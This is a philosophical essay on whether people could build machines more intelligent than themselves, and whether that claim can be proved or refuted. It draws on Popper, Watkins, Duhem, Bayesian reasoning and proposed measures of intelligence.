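# Can people build machines more intelligent than themselves? The argument that neither answer can be proved or refuted

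## The claim and the argument that it cannot be tested

Philosophers, mathematicians and engineers have argued since the first electronic computers of the 1940s over whether people can build a machine more intelligent than themselves. The positive claim is that people can build such a machine, and the negative claim is that they cannot. Both claims concern what is possible at any time and by any method. The positive claim therefore does not have to include a date, and the negative claim means more than that engineers have failed so far.

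A third position, the unfalsifiability argument, is that the dispute can never end because neither claim can be proved or refuted. It is appealing because each side can explain away whatever happens. A believer can blame a failure on poor engineering, and a sceptic can attribute a success to a trick or to a kind of cleverness that falls short of intelligence.

People who hold the negative claim mean different things by it. The AI researcher François Chollet, quoted in Mind Matters' *AI Just Needs a Bigger Truck!* (2018), wrote that "a single human brain, on its own," cannot design an intelligence greater than itself. Someone could accept this narrow claim and still believe that a large team, drawing on centuries of other people's science, might design one. Landgrebe and Smith go much further in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, arguing that no machine could even equal human intelligence.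 The phrase "its builders" also leaves open whether the machine must outdo one engineer, the whole team or everyone whose work went into it.

### Can a maker give what it lacks?

The negative claim often rests on the intuition that a maker cannot give what it does not have. On this view, a machine does what its design makes it do, and the design came from a person, so the machine cannot be more intelligent than that person.

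The mathematician Alan Turing challenged a similar claim in a radio talk around 1951. The talk was for *The '51 Society*, a BBC Home Service programme produced in Manchester. According to the editorial introduction to *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory (c.1951)*, each week's guest gave a presentation and a panel then discussed it. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Turing set out to question the saying "You cannot make a machine to think for you", which people usually accepted without question. He thought the saying was convincing in large part because of the machines people knew. Commercial machinery did one specific job, often repeating the same operations without variety.

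Turing contended that people can build machines that simulate the behaviour of the human mind very closely, mistakes included. He did not think he could state this claim exactly. It would not be enough to say that the machine will produce any given true statement sooner or later, because a machine that prints every possible statement would do the same. About half of that machine's output would be false, so its verdicts would be worthless. The claim therefore had to be that true statements would come more often than they do from such a machine. Turing said that how a machine actually reacted to circumstances would prove his claim, "if indeed it can be proved at all".

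He then asked what such a proof might look like. A sufficiently elaborate machine could do well on any range of tests, but Turing thought people would hardly accept this as adequate. The machine would reveal its limits by making the same sort of mistake repeatedly, and no argument from outside could correct it. A machine that learned from experience would be more impressive, but its builder could cheat by arranging the experiences to produce a structure he had planned in advance. Turing considered this almost as bad as hiding a man inside the machine. To prevent it, he proposed that a schoolmaster who knows nothing of the machine's inner workings do all the teaching. The mechanic who built the machine may keep it running, and may return it to an earlier state and ask for the lessons to be repeated, but may not take part in them. Turing could not define fair teaching mathematically either,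 though he suggested that this arrangement would be adequate in practice.

In his remark about proof, Turing doubted that anyone could prove that a machine imitates the mind. The remark does not address whether a machine can surpass the mind, which he discussed only at the end of the talk. There he assumed for the sake of argument that such machines were possible and considered the consequences. He thought it probable that they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". They would not die, they could sharpen their wits on one another, and at some stage people would have to expect them to take control. One might infer that superiority must be harder to prove than imitation, since imitation at least has an original to compare with, but Turing did not draw that inference.

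Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, addresses the intuition that makers cannot create anything greater than themselves in *The Paradox of Up-Creation*, an essay on his blog, The Technium. The essay is undated, but its place in the numbering of the blog's posts suggests that it came before *What Comes After Minds?*, which The Technium published in December 2008. Kelly grants that much everyday experience supports the intuition. Puppets do not breathe, statues do not reproduce, and most copies that people make of themselves are inferior to the original. He then gives counterexamples. Children outdo their parents, characters in novels outlive their authors by centuries, and a school calculator does arithmetic thousands of times better than the pupil who holds it. His largest example is evolution, a process with almost no intelligence, which produced human minds. Kelly calls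 the making of something greater by something lesser "up-creation", and he has no doubt that it happens.

Still, Kelly does not conclude that people can create a mind greater than their own. He argues that doing so takes some threshold amount of mind to begin with. A frog will not invent a program that can guide a frog's head to catch flies, and even a chimpanzee probably falls below the threshold. People assume "with much hubris and without any proof" that humans, taken collectively, are above it. They can vaguely imagine a greater mind, and they mistake this for being able to build one. In another essay on The Technium, Kelly also writes that nobody knows where the threshold lies or where humans stand in relation to it.

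Kelly's most quoted phrase, "act of faith", refers to the belief that *all* possible things can be up-created from us, with each new mind building the next without end. A person could reject that belief and still think that people can build one machine somewhat more intelligent than they are. Of this more modest belief, Kelly says only that it lacks proof and that the record so far was "negative and bleak". The record he considered was short and stops in 1997, when IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, so his verdict on the evidence applies only to the machines of the last century. His point about the threshold does not depend on the date in the same way.

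### What "unfalsifiable" means

A statement is falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it. "All the eggs in this box are fresh" is falsifiable because one rotten egg would contradict it. A statement is verifiable if some possible observation would establish it. "There is a spare key somewhere in this house" is verifiable because finding the key would establish it. The observation only has to be possible, so both examples qualify even if nobody has opened the box or searched the house.

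But an observation can rarely test a claim by itself. Suppose a traveller believes her suitcase weighs less than 20 kilograms, and her bathroom scale shows 23. The reading counts against her belief only if the scale is accurate. That is an auxiliary assumption, which people must take for granted before an observation can count for or against a claim. She can keep her belief about the suitcase by rejecting the assumption and blaming the scale.

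Runestone Academy's open textbook *Falsifiability* gives two examples from biology. The theory that all life on earth has a common ancestor is falsifiable, because a new species with almost entirely different DNA would contradict "or at least bring into question" the theory. The doctrine that a supernatural agent created every species in its current form is unfalsifiable, because a believer can attribute any result to the creator's will. The qualification in the first example allows for auxiliary assumptions, such as that the DNA sample was not contaminated, which a biologist would want to check before giving up common descent.

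People often use three other words in place of "unfalsifiable", though each means something different. One of them, "unproved", means that nobody has found a proof yet. When Turing gave his talk, mathematicians had worked on Fermat's last theorem for hundreds of years without learning whether it was true. Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s, so it had been provable all along. Kelly's complaint that people assume their own ability "without any proof" is also about something unproved, and by itself it gives no reason to think that a proof will never be found.

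"False" is even less accurate, because no observation can refute an unfalsifiable statement. Anyone who uses the unfalsifiability argument to dismiss either the positive or the negative claim as an error has therefore misused it.

"Meaningless" is the hardest term to keep separate from "unfalsifiable", because Kelly himself later moved towards it. In The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), he argued that intelligence is not a single dimension and that "smarter than humans" is therefore "a meaningless concept", words that The New Atlantis quotes. If that is right, neither the positive nor the negative claim has any content, so no evidence could bear on either. The unfalsifiability argument depends on the claims having meaning, because its conclusion is that people may or may not be able to build the machine and that no one could find out which.

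The argument's name is also slightly too narrow. The argument is not only that neither claim can be falsified, but also that neither can be verified, whether by observation or by proof from general principles.

### The argument in five premises

The unfalsifiability argument has no standard text. One writer makes the point about failed attempts, another makes the point about tests, and some of them reject the conclusion. The version below is a reconstruction that puts these points in order.

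1. Failures never show that success is impossible. However many attempts to build a machine more intelligent than its builders have failed, the next attempt may succeed.
2. A success counts as one only under an agreed criterion of intelligence, that is, a rule that says which of two agents is the more intelligent. There is no agreed criterion.
3. For strength, speed and flight there were agreed criteria. The history of machines that outdid people in those respects therefore does not carry over to intelligence.
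4. No accepted law of nature or mathematical theorem decides the matter.
5. A test such as the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human being in typed conversation, only moves the dispute to the test.

The conclusion is that neither the positive nor the negative claim can be proved or refuted.

The negative claim is the denial of the positive one, so a proof of either would refute the other. The argument therefore has to show that neither claim can be established, either by observation or from general principles. The premise about failures is meant to show that observation cannot establish the negative claim, and the premise about the missing criterion is meant to show that it cannot establish the positive one. The criterion is an auxiliary assumption here, like the accuracy of the bathroom scale. The premise about laws and theorems rules out establishing either claim from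 general principles. The remaining two premises defend the point about the criterion against the obvious replies that people have settled such questions about machines before and that one could simply devise a test.

The first premise appears almost word for word in Mind Matters (2024). The article says that "at first glance" the theory of true AI is not falsifiable, since the lack of a suitable algorithm today does not mean that nobody will discover one tomorrow. It then rejects this reasoning, arguing that science can prove a negative, as the conservation of energy rules out perpetual motion machines however many inventors are still trying. This objection does not refute the premise about failures, because perpetual motion was ruled out by a physical principle and not by the inventors' failures. It applies instead to the fourth premise. A defender of the argument has to maintain that no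 accepted principle rules out intelligent machines as the conservation of energy rules out perpetual motion.

Landgrebe and Smith think they have a proof of the negative claim. They argue that the human brain and nervous system form a complex dynamic system, and that nobody can model such a system mathematically in a way that can run on a computer. If they are right, the negative claim has been proved, and the fourth premise is wrong or soon will be. The word "accepted" matters in that premise because people have offered such proofs, and the premise is only that none has won general assent.

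Kelly's account of the Deep Blue match illustrates the second premise. He writes that a program able to beat the world champion must "by definition" be smarter at chess than any human. A few paragraphs later, he describes the second game, in which Deep Blue made a move so brilliant that Kasparov felt certain a human player was behind it. Kelly concludes that Kasparov lost to an intelligence very much like a human one, not a greater one. He therefore describes the same match both as a machine outdoing people and as a machine resembling them, and no move on the board could decide between the two descriptions. Turing met a similar difficulty in 1951. He wanted to say that one machine might develop to as high a degree as another, but found that he could not say it accurately because the idea of a "degree of development" was subjective.

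Maguire, Moser and Maguire (2020) take the worry further in *Are people smarter than machines?*, arguing that the question of whether machines can emulate human abilities is not even well defined. Kelly, in another post on The Technium, says only that it is very difficult to imagine precisely how a mind could be superior to ours. Kelly's weaker point is enough to defend the second premise. So is the still weaker point that informed people can watch the same performance and keep disagreeing about whether it was the more intelligent one.

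The contrast with speed in the third premise depends on there being little to disagree about when judging who won a race. Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) mentions "a man for losing in a race against an aeroplane", and readers can tell who lost without a theory of speed.

On the fifth premise, Mind Matters (2020) makes a case against the Turing test that many critics share. The test is subjective because it depends on whether the machine convinces human judges, and some judges may be easier to persuade because they want it to pass. Fooling people, however impressive, is also not the same as having human-level intelligence. The article's example is the chatbot Eugene Goostman, which passed a Turing test competition in 2014. Turing's radio talk gives the premise some support, since he too thought that doing well on a range of tests would fall short of proof. But his complaint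 was about machines that cannot learn from their mistakes, and he answered it by proposing a better trial, with the schoolmaster and the mechanic kept apart. According to the fifth premise, the two sides would disagree about any improved test as well.

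## The logical form of the claim and what could refute it

The first premise of the unfalsifiability argument is that failures never show success to be impossible. This premise rests on the logical form of the claim, so a reader can check it without knowing anything about computers.

### One machine would be enough

The philosopher Karl Popper (1959), in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, proposed that scientists adopt rules of method that keep their statements falsifiable. In section 15 he compared existential statements, which are claims that at least one thing of some kind exists ("There are white ravens"), with universal statements, which are claims about every thing of some kind ("All ravens are black"). A universal statement is equivalent to a denial that something exists ("There is no raven that is not black"), and Popper likened laws of nature, written this way, to prohibitions.

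A single white raven would establish the existential statement that a white raven exists and refute the universal statement that no raven is white. A million black ravens would not refute the first statement or establish the second, because nobody can search the whole world, past and future, for a white one. So observation can verify an existential statement but cannot falsify it, and the reverse is true of a prohibition, such as the second statement.

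The positive claim has the same logical form as the statement about white ravens, and the negative claim is a prohibition. One machine that people recognised as more intelligent than its builders would prove the positive claim and refute the negative one. The old cabinetmaker to whom Popper was apprenticed in Vienna understood this. He had spent years on models of a perpetual motion machine, and in Popper's *Unended Quest* he says of the doubters that "once it's been made they'll talk different".

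The premise about failures is therefore correct, but it gives no reason to think that a successful attempt could not establish the positive claim. The unfalsifiability argument needs its premise about the missing criterion to support that conclusion.

The word "can" makes the positive claim even harder to refute than the one about ravens. A complete record of human history would be enough to settle whether anyone ever kept a white raven. But if that record contained no machine more intelligent than people, they might still have been able to build one and have run out of money, banned the research or died out first. If the record did contain such a machine, it would show that people can build one.

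### Four readings

How much of the question a single machine would settle depends on what it has to outperform. The table gives four readings of the positive claim. In the first three, "verify" assumes that people have agreed on how to score the tasks.

| Reading of the positive claim | What would verify it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| **One task:** people can build a machine that outdoes its builders at some mental task | One machine that beats its builders at one task | No observation; only a general law that excludes such machines |
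| **Nearly all tasks:** people can build a machine that outdoes its builders at nearly all mental tasks | One machine that beats its builders almost everywhere on an agreed list of tasks | No observation; only a general law that excludes such machines |
| **All of humanity:** people can build a machine that outdoes humanity working together | One machine that does better on an agreed list than all people cooperating | No observation; only a general law that excludes such machines |
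| **Every level:** for every level of intelligence, a being at that level can build something above it | No observation, since any run of successes leaves higher levels untried | No observation, since a being that has failed so far may still succeed; a law that set a ceiling on intelligence would contradict it |

If "more intelligent" means better at one task, people have already built machines more intelligent than themselves. A calculator does arithmetic better than its designers, and Deep Blue played better chess than any of its programmers. Anyone who still says people can't build such machines must mean "more intelligent" in a stronger sense.

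On the nearly-all-tasks reading, whether the claim can be verified depends on the list of tasks. If two hundred tasks were listed beforehand, one machine could verify the claim by outperforming its builders at nearly all of them. Without a fixed list, both sides have more difficulty. The negative claim becomes that for every machine people build, there are many mental tasks at which its builders still do better. A sceptic can maintain this indefinitely, because when a machine masters the tasks he named, he can look for others, and nobody can show him that none remain.

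The idea of a machine outdoing all of humanity working together is clear enough, but it would be difficult to test directly because nobody can get everyone to take part. The nearest substitute is a problem that many able people have worked on for a long time without success. A machine that solves such a problem has outdone humanity's efforts on it so far, which is a major result but covers only one task.

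### For every level, something above it

The every-level reading, which Kelly called an "act of faith", differs in kind from the others. In Mind Matters News' *What AI Machines Won't Be Able to Achieve*, Selmer Bringsjord, who directs an AI and reasoning laboratory at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, traces the idea to the statistician I. J. Good. In Good's idea, machines first match human intelligence, then build smarter machines, which do the same. Many people call the resulting runaway growth the Singularity. Bringsjord points out that a rigorous version of the argument uses mathematical induction, which proves a first case and then proves that each case implies the next, so that all the cases follow. The every-level reading supplies the second part of that proof. Watching machines climb ten levels would not establish it, because the eleventh might be the last.

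Logicians call a statement of this form an all-and-some statement, meaning that it says that for every thing of one kind there is some thing of another kind. J. W. N. Watkins, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, examined such statements in *Between Analytic and Empirical* (1957) and again in *Confirmable and Influential Metaphysics* (1958). One of his examples is "Every substance is soluble in some solvent". A chemist cannot verify it, because she would have to test every substance there is. She cannot falsify it either, because it doesn't specify which solvent will work. Even if gold has resisted every liquid in her laboratory, she might still find a solvent that dissolves it.

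Some statements with this grammar can be tested. Watkins contrasts "Everybody has a soul-mate somewhere" with "Everybody has a mother". A man who fails to find his soul-mate hasn't refuted the first statement, because it includes no directions for finding her. The second becomes testable once someone adds that a child and its mother were joined by an umbilical cord. An investigator could then trace a person's life back to its beginning and find that it had started in a test tube with no cord. The claim about machines can also be made testable by adding to it. "A being at any level can build something above it within fifty years of trying" is refutable, because a being could try for fifty years and fail.

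Watkins also insisted that an untestable all-and-some statement is neither meaningless nor empty. The doctrine about solvents is compatible with the report that nobody has ever seen gold dissolve, but it conflicts with the hypothesis that gold is insoluble, which chemists can test. The every-level reading likewise conflicts with any law that sets an upper limit on intelligence. If physicists or mathematicians established such a law, it would refute the reading, even though no single observation could.

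The philosopher Carl Hempel, whose work had supplied the solvent example, called Watkins's arguments stimulating but did not think they established a class of statements that are factual yet not empirical (Hempel 1958). Hempel and Watkins agreed that nobody can strictly verify or falsify the solvent statement, but they disagreed over the word "empirical". Hempel had himself written that no report of observations entails or contradicts the statement, but he counted it as empirical because observations could still raise or lower its standing.

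The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, the founding document of AI research, rests on a conjecture of the same logical form. *Can Machines Have Common Sense?* in The New Atlantis quotes its claim that "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" can be described so precisely that a machine could simulate it. This means that for every feature, some such description exists. A feature that nobody has managed to describe does not refute the conjecture, and no list of described features proves it. The conjecture still launched a field of research, and Watkins thought that untestable doctrines often help in this way by telling researchers what to look for.

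So the unfalsifiability argument succeeds against the every-level reading because of that reading's logical form alone, without the premise about the criterion. But few people need a claim that strong. Someone can doubt that minds will keep building better minds forever and still expect people to build one machine more intelligent than themselves.

### What "can" means

"People can build such a machine" might mean that the laws of physics allow it, that people could build it with the brains, materials and time they could bring to the task, or that they will have built it by some date. If people completed one by 2040, that would show that they could build it, and anything people could build is allowed by physics. The reverse does not hold, because physics may allow a machine that people could never work out how to assemble, and people may be able to build one that they have not built by 2040.

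Evidence for the claim in one sense is often too weak to support it in another. Human minds exist, so physics allows matter to be arranged into something as intelligent as a person, and it would be odd if physics allowed nothing more intelligent than the human brain. This is a fair argument about physical possibility, but it does not address Kelly's doubt about human means, which is whether people are intelligent enough to build such a machine.

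Putting a date on the claim changes its logical form. "By the end of 2040 a machine will outdo its builders at these fifty tasks" can be verified or falsified, because anyone can check at the end of 2040. Watkins gives a medical example. A man searches for a cure for some disease and gives up after repeated disappointments. He has in effect refuted the hypothesis that a cure exists which is "discoverable after, say, three years' hard research". If he had gone on searching for ever, his belief in a cure would have been an article of faith. The condition of "hard research" matters as much as the three years, because if nobody tries, a missed deadline is little evidence of what trying would have achieved.

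In a 1957 talk, the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would "be the world's chess champion" (quoted in Open Philanthropy, 2016). That forecast was false. But the missed deadline did not refute the claim that people can build such a computer, because that claim had no date, and Deep Blue proved it true in 1997. Those who had concluded from Simon's failure that a machine could never do it had made the mistake described in the premise about failures.

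In the same talk, Simon also predicted that within ten years a computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. This is harder to test than the chess forecast, even with a date attached, because critics disagree and may mark a piece down after learning who or what composed it. The New Atlantis also quotes his later forecast that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". That forecast was easier to refute than either of the others, because a single job that machines could not do in 1985 was enough to refute it, and there were thousands of such jobs.

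Besides adding a date, we can make an existential claim testable by using a theory to predict properties of the thing said to exist. Popper's example was a missing chemical element, number 72. The bare statement that it existed gave chemists no guidance, and their searches failed until the physicist Niels Bohr used his theory of the atom to predict several of its properties. They then found it and named it hafnium. A theory of intelligence that predicted which machine would surpass its builders, and at what, would likewise make the positive claim testable.

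### Moved deadlines and the charge of faith

The computer scientist Erik Larson argued in *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that predicting a year for true AI does not make the claim refutable, because if the year passes without it, "another one can be forecast, a few decades into the future". He concluded that AI in this sense is unfalsifiable and therefore unscientific. The quotation site Quotewise reproduces the passage.

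In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) found the pattern he describes. Experts and non-experts alike most often predicted that AI would arrive in 15 to 25 years, and the expert forecasts were indistinguishable from those that had already failed. If the predicted arrival stays the same distance away whatever the year, the forecasts probably reflect forecasters' habits more than the state of the machines.

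But each of those forecasts was falsifiable, and the ones that failed were falsified. A person who replaces a failed date with a later one has made a new statement, which people can also test. The undated belief behind the forecasts is unfalsifiable because of its form, regardless of what its believers do, so nobody can refute it by waiting. Larson also complains that "we just have to wait around and see", but astronomers test predictions of eclipses in the same way. His complaint is better taken as a criticism of forecasters' conduct. Popper held that the rules of science must not protect any statement against falsification. A forecaster who changes the date without explaining what went wrong is protecting his belief, but one who explains the error and commits himself to something that people can check sooner is not.

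Larson's target is narrower than the positive claim. According to The Wire Science's *In Erik Larson's New Book, a Cogent Case Against the Inevitability*, he says at the outset that he wants to debunk the inevitability of true AI, not its possibility. He could be right about every forecaster he criticises without supporting the negative claim.

Bringsjord and two co-authors argued in 2012 that believers in the Singularity are fideists, people who hold a belief on faith because neither reasoning nor experience supports it. They compared the Singularity to the miracles of Christian creeds, as a momentous event that nobody has seen and that is far away in time, but added that it might still happen. Vernor Vinge, the novelist and computer scientist who had popularised the term, replied that pure reasoning is of little use outside mathematics and that planners should consider several scenarios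 and watch for symptoms and benchmarks. He did not object to some faith, which he thought entrepreneurs needed.

Vinge's reply is sensible, but there is a more direct one. The charge concerns people's grounds for a belief, and a person can believe a testable statement on faith. A gambler may be certain, without good grounds, that his horse will win the next race, but he will find out within minutes whether he was right. The charge is also about endless self-improvement, the every-level reading, and does not apply to the belief that people can build one superior machine.

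Bringsjord's own remarks also treat the subject as testable. He complains to Mind Matters News that the date of the Singularity "always keeps getting moved out", and suggests that people who predict it bet on the dates they have picked. He also says that a machine given a single sentence could not instantly turn it into a coherent 500-word story, except perhaps by plagiarism. This is the kind of prohibition Popper had in mind. Chatbots now write such stories on request, and anyone who suspects plagiarism can supply a sentence so unusual that no story on the internet begins with it.

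### What a test leaves open

The exception for plagiarism is an example of a general difficulty, which philosophers name after the French physicist Pierre Duhem. As with the traveller's suitcase and her bathroom scale, every test is of a claim together with its auxiliary assumptions, and a failed prediction shows only that something in the whole collection is false. In symbols, with T for the claim, A₁ and A₂ for the assumptions and O for the predicted observation:

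If (T and A₁ and A₂), then O.
Not O.
Therefore not (T and A₁ and A₂).

The last line does not single out T as the error. In a passage that Watkins quotes, Duhem wrote that there is an error among the premises, but "where this error lies is just what it does not tell us".

Larson's book set out hard questions about language as challenges for AI. His 2026 essay *After AI* reports that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, took in the book along with much else, and that its AI then "impressively" answered the questions. Let T be the claim that a machine of this type cannot understand language well enough to answer them, and A₁ the assumption that it has not seen them before. The machine answered, so at least one of T and A₁ is false, and since the company had the book, a sceptic can reasonably blame A₁. Larson grants that there has been a "quantum jump" in capability, though he still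 thinks that human intelligence works quite differently.

Believers can avoid refutation in the same way. Someone who predicted success by 1985 can say that the theory was right but the computers were too slow, or that governments cut the funding.

But excuses of this sort are available in every science. Popper conceded that "no conclusive disproof of a theory can ever be produced", since its defenders can always call the experiment unreliable or say that the discrepancy will disappear as understanding advances. Defenders of Newton used both replies against Einstein. If the availability of an excuse made a claim unfalsifiable, every scientific claim would be unfalsifiable, including Newton's mechanics and the statement that all ravens are black, which someone could defend against a white raven by saying it had been painted.

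In practice scientists get past Duhem's difficulty by testing the assumptions separately. The traveller who distrusts her bathroom scale can put a known weight on it. Someone who suspects that a machine had already seen Larson's questions can write new ones and keep them off the internet until the test. To show that intelligence is a special case, a defender of the unfalsifiability argument has to find an auxiliary assumption that people cannot check in this way. The obvious candidate is the criterion of intelligence itself, since there seems to be nothing whose intelligence is already known that people could check it against.

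### Evidence short of proof

The discussion so far has concerned conclusive proof and refutation, which people seldom have. Popper warned that whoever insists on strict proof or strict disproof in the empirical sciences "will never benefit from experience". Bringsjord similarly argues that after repeated failures, believers in AI must at some point infer that there is a fundamental problem. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising the probability of a belief given new evidence, shows how strongly such failures can support that inference.

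Suppose that someone is undecided about whether people can build a machine more intelligent than its builders, and gives it a probability of 0.5. Suppose also that if it is possible, each decade of work has a 10% chance of success. The chance that *n* decades in a row all fail is then 0.9ⁿ if success is possible, and 1 if it is impossible. The theorem gives the probability that success is possible after *n* failures:

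0.5 × 0.9ⁿ / (0.5 × 0.9ⁿ + 0.5)

After one failed decade the probability is about 0.47. After seven, roughly the time from the Dartmouth workshop to 2026, it is about 0.32, and after twenty it is about 0.11. Because it never reaches zero, the premise that failures do not show success to be impossible is correct, but each failure is still evidence against the possibility of success.

The example assumes that the last seven decades of attempts failed. But they succeeded on the one-task reading, and people disagree about whether recent machines already qualify on the stronger readings.

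The result also depends heavily on the assumed 10%, as the table shows for someone who again starts at 0.5.

| Chance of success per decade, if success is possible | Probability that it is possible after 7 failed decades | After 20 failed decades |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.08 | less than 0.001 |
| 10% | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| 1% | 0.48 | 0.45 |

Seven failures should have greatly changed the minds of optimists who expected quick success, but hardly those of people who always thought the task enormously hard. Watkins noticed the same thing about mermaids. An explorer who searches a random tenth of a stretch of sea has a 10% chance of finding a mermaid that is there, so finding none is modest evidence that there isn't one. The same search is weaker evidence if the sea is larger, and no evidence if the sea has no boundary. A believer can therefore always propose a slower timetable, but someone who now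 puts the chance at 1% per decade can no longer tell investors to expect the machine soon.

Popper would have rejected this reasoning, since he denied that evidence could make a theory even probable. Those who accept it can apply it to disputed successes as well as failures. Suppose that after the seven failed decades a machine does very well on a long list of new tasks, and that this is three times as likely if people can build a machine more intelligent than themselves as if they cannot. The probability that they can then rises from 0.32 to about 0.59. A sceptic who distrusts the tasks will want a ratio lower than three, and may have good reasons. To justify a ratio of exactly one, he has to explain why the machine would be just as likely to do well if people could never build one more intelligent than themselves.

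## What "more intelligent" means and whether it can be measured

A sceptic who distrusts the tasks on which a machine did well is questioning the criterion of intelligence. The second premise of the unfalsifiability argument is that people have not agreed on a criterion, so no machine could establish the positive claim. They have indeed not agreed, but two people with different criteria can still reach the same verdict on a particular machine. Whether they do depends on what kind of comparison "more intelligent" is.

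### Ranks and amounts

An ordinal scale puts things in order without showing how far apart they are. Finishing places in a marathon are ordinal, since the runner in second place may be one second or ten minutes behind the winner. A ratio scale has equal units and a true zero, so we can also say that one amount is twice another. If strength means the weight a person can lift, someone who lifts 100 kilograms is twice as strong as someone who lifts 50, and the ratio is the same in pounds.

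"Twice as intelligent" has no fixed meaning, because intelligence has no unit and no agreed zero. IQ scores only rank people. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) explains that psychologists originally divided a child's mental age by the child's real age and multiplied by 100, so a ten-year-old who performed like a normal twelve-year-old had an IQ of 120. Psychologists have since abandoned mental age, and modern tests fit the results to a bell curve with an average of 100. On the usual American scale, a score of 130 means that about 98% of people did worse, but someone who scores 140 is not twice as intelligent as someone who scores 70. Legg and Hutter think such a scale would suit machines badly, because some machines may outperform others by many orders of magnitude and the group being compared changes as technology advances.

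Kelly (2017), who calls "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept, reports that he asked many AI experts for evidence of exponential gains in intelligence, and that they all agreed there was no metric for it. This is a good objection to the claim that machines double in intelligence every few years. But the claim that a machine can be *more* intelligent than its builders only requires ranking the two. People knew that diamond was harder than glass, because it scratches glass, long before anyone had a unit of hardness.

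### Three tasks and two machines

Even a ranking can be hard to establish when there are several tasks. Suppose a builder and two machines take tests in writing, calculation and planning, each marked out of 100. The last two columns give their overall scores under two sets of weights.

| | Writing | Calculation | Planning | Equal weights | Weights 0.6, 0.1, 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builder | 90 | 40 | 70 | 66.7 | 79 |
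| Machine A | 60 | 95 | 65 | 73.3 | 65 |
| Machine B | 92 | 95 | 75 | 87.3 | 87.2 |

Machine A beats the builder if the three tasks count equally. The builder wins if writing counts for 0.6 of the total, calculation for 0.1 and planning for 0.3. With weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ for the three tasks, machine A's lead over the builder is

55w₂ − 30w₁ − 5w₃

which may be positive or negative. Nothing in the scores determines the weights, so two people can agree about every mark and still disagree about whether machine A is more intelligent than its builder.

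Machine B's lead is

2w₁ + 55w₂ + 5w₃

Since no weight is negative and at least one is above zero, this lead is always positive. This is dominance, meaning that one agent does at least as well as another on every task compared, and better on at least one. Machine B stays ahead even if an examiner changes the marking, for example by deciding that two extra marks in writing are worth ten in planning, as long as better work still gets the higher mark. So dominance needs only an ordinal scale for each task. To rank the builder against machine A, people must also decide how many points of calculation are worth a point of writing.

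The second premise is therefore right about mixed cases, in which each side does better at something, because those comparisons can't be settled until people agree on how to weight the tasks. It is wrong about dominance, where the result is the same under any weights, provided that people agree on the list of tasks. A sceptic can still turn dominance into a mixed case by naming a fourth task at which the builder beats machine B, such as comforting a grieving friend.

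### Four proposed criteria

Several researchers have tried to close the mixed cases by fixing the tasks and weights in advance. Legg and Hutter went furthest. They take intelligence to be an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, where an environment is anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as a maze or a game of chess. Their formula for the universal intelligence of an agent π is

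Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate and whose total reward has a fixed limit. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so an environment that takes ten more bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much. The chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because it does well in only one environment, while a crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward scores higher.

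The formula gives every agent a single number, but nobody can calculate it exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. The length of a program also depends on the language it is written in, or more precisely on the "reference machine" that runs it. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that the theoretical agent with the highest possible score on one reference machine can score close to the minimum on another. On some machines, an agent that does nothing scores close to the maximum. They regard these reference machines as unnatural, but they know of no satisfactory definition of a natural one.

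In practice the measure may be more stable than this suggests. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) tested agents on randomly sampled programs from a simple reference machine. The agents they expected to be more intelligent scored higher, and minor changes to the machine made no qualitative difference, though Legg and Veness acknowledged that this was only one data point. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) raises a different problem. Almost all environments take more than 100 bits to describe, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on those that take 100 or fewer, so brilliant performance in very complex environments could add almost nothing to its score.

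Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, separates intelligence from skill, since a programmer can give a machine skill at one task by supplying enough training data or built-in knowledge. He defines the intelligence of a system as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". If two systems start with similar knowledge and get a similar amount of practice at tasks that nobody told them about in advance, the one that ends up more skilled is the more intelligent. The definition also takes account of how far the test differs from the practice, which Chollet calls generalization difficulty:

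GD = H(solution | practice solution) / H(solution)

Here H(solution) is the length of the shortest program that does well enough in the test. The numerator is the length of the shortest program that could produce such a solution from the shortest program that performed perfectly during practice. If a good solution is 1,000 bits long, and 200 bits are enough to derive it from the practice solution, the difficulty is 0.2.

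Chollet does not present this as the one true definition. It also requires someone to assign a value to each task, and he acknowledges that these values are subjective, so the problem of the weights returns. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, also raises doubt about whether the broad everyday idea of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, although efficient learning is surely a sign of it. Machine B might beat its builder at all three tasks and still be less intelligent in Chollet's sense if it needed the equivalent of ten thousand years of practice. Anyone who accepts his view has to add speed of learning to the comparison and then see whether the machine still dominates.

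The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence in the 1990s as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in "practically every field". *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song et al., 2025) restates his idea as an AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Applying this criterion means listing the fields, comparing the machine with people in each and allowing a few exceptions, but people can disagree about which exceptions are acceptable. If a machine outperforms people in 97 fields out of 100 but does worse in wisdom, friendship and moral judgement, some people will say that it is smarter in practically every field, and others that it falls short in the ones that matter.

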